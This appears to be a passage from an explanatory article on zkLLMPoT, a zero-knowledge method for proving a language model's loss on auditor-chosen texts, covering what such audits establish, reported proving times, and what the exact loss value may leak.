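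Liang and colleagues prove a fact about the training run's result, which avoids the computation needed to prove the run itself. Xia and colleagues therefore class zkLLMPoT as a training audit, separate from systems that prove each training step.

The auditor first chooses a measure and an acceptable range. The developer commits to the weights θ, and only then does the auditor choose the test texts S. The developer proves that

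v = L(f(θ, S)),

where f is the network, L is the chosen measure and v is the result. Luck and colleagues recommended the same order for test scores.

The usual measure is the *loss*, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. In earlier experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text reduced the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, which means the typical probability of the correct token rose from 27% to 37%. But the loss on the kind of text the model was originally trained on rose from 1.19 to 1.63, so a hospital should ask for more than one measurement.

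The developer can also commit to a second checkpoint and prove that the new model does better than the old one. For example, it could show that Tern-2 has a lower loss than Alder-72B on patient notes that the auditor chose. But this wouldn't prove that Tern-2 descends from Alder-72B, because an unrelated model good at medical text would also pass. The proof also doesn't establish a limit on the compute used in training, since the same weights could result from 10²³ or 10²⁶ operations.

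An unusually low loss on a particular patient's record is some evidence that the record was in Tern-2's training dataset, since the model may have memorised it. A normal loss doesn't prove that the record was absent, because models don't memorise all their training data.

Liang and colleagues report running times for fourteen configurations of OPT, Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. For 512 tokens on one GPU, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for the largest model, with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the same four models took another 138 to 206 seconds, but a developer has to do this only once per checkpoint. If that time keeps growing in proportion to the number of parameters, committing to Tern-2 would take two and a half to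 three hours.

These times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, with artificial numbers in place of real weights and some values interpolated. They don't show how long one complete proof of a real model would take. They also leave out the backward pass and the weight updates, which zkLLMPoT doesn't prove. Because it skips these steps, the times don't depend on how long the training run was, and Liang and colleagues can handle models more than a hundred times as large as Kaizen's.

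zkLLMPoT makes the architecture public, so its proof hides less about Tern-2's design than the 2026 training proposal aims to. But it protects the weights better, because each row of weights gets its own random value in the commitment, which prevents the auditor from testing guesses about that row.

The auditor still learns the exact value of v. If it could repeatedly request the loss on a single token, it would collect exact probabilities, the kind of data Carlini and colleagues used to recover a model's last layer. The developer could insist on one large set of texts per audit and use a range proof to show only that the average loss is acceptable.
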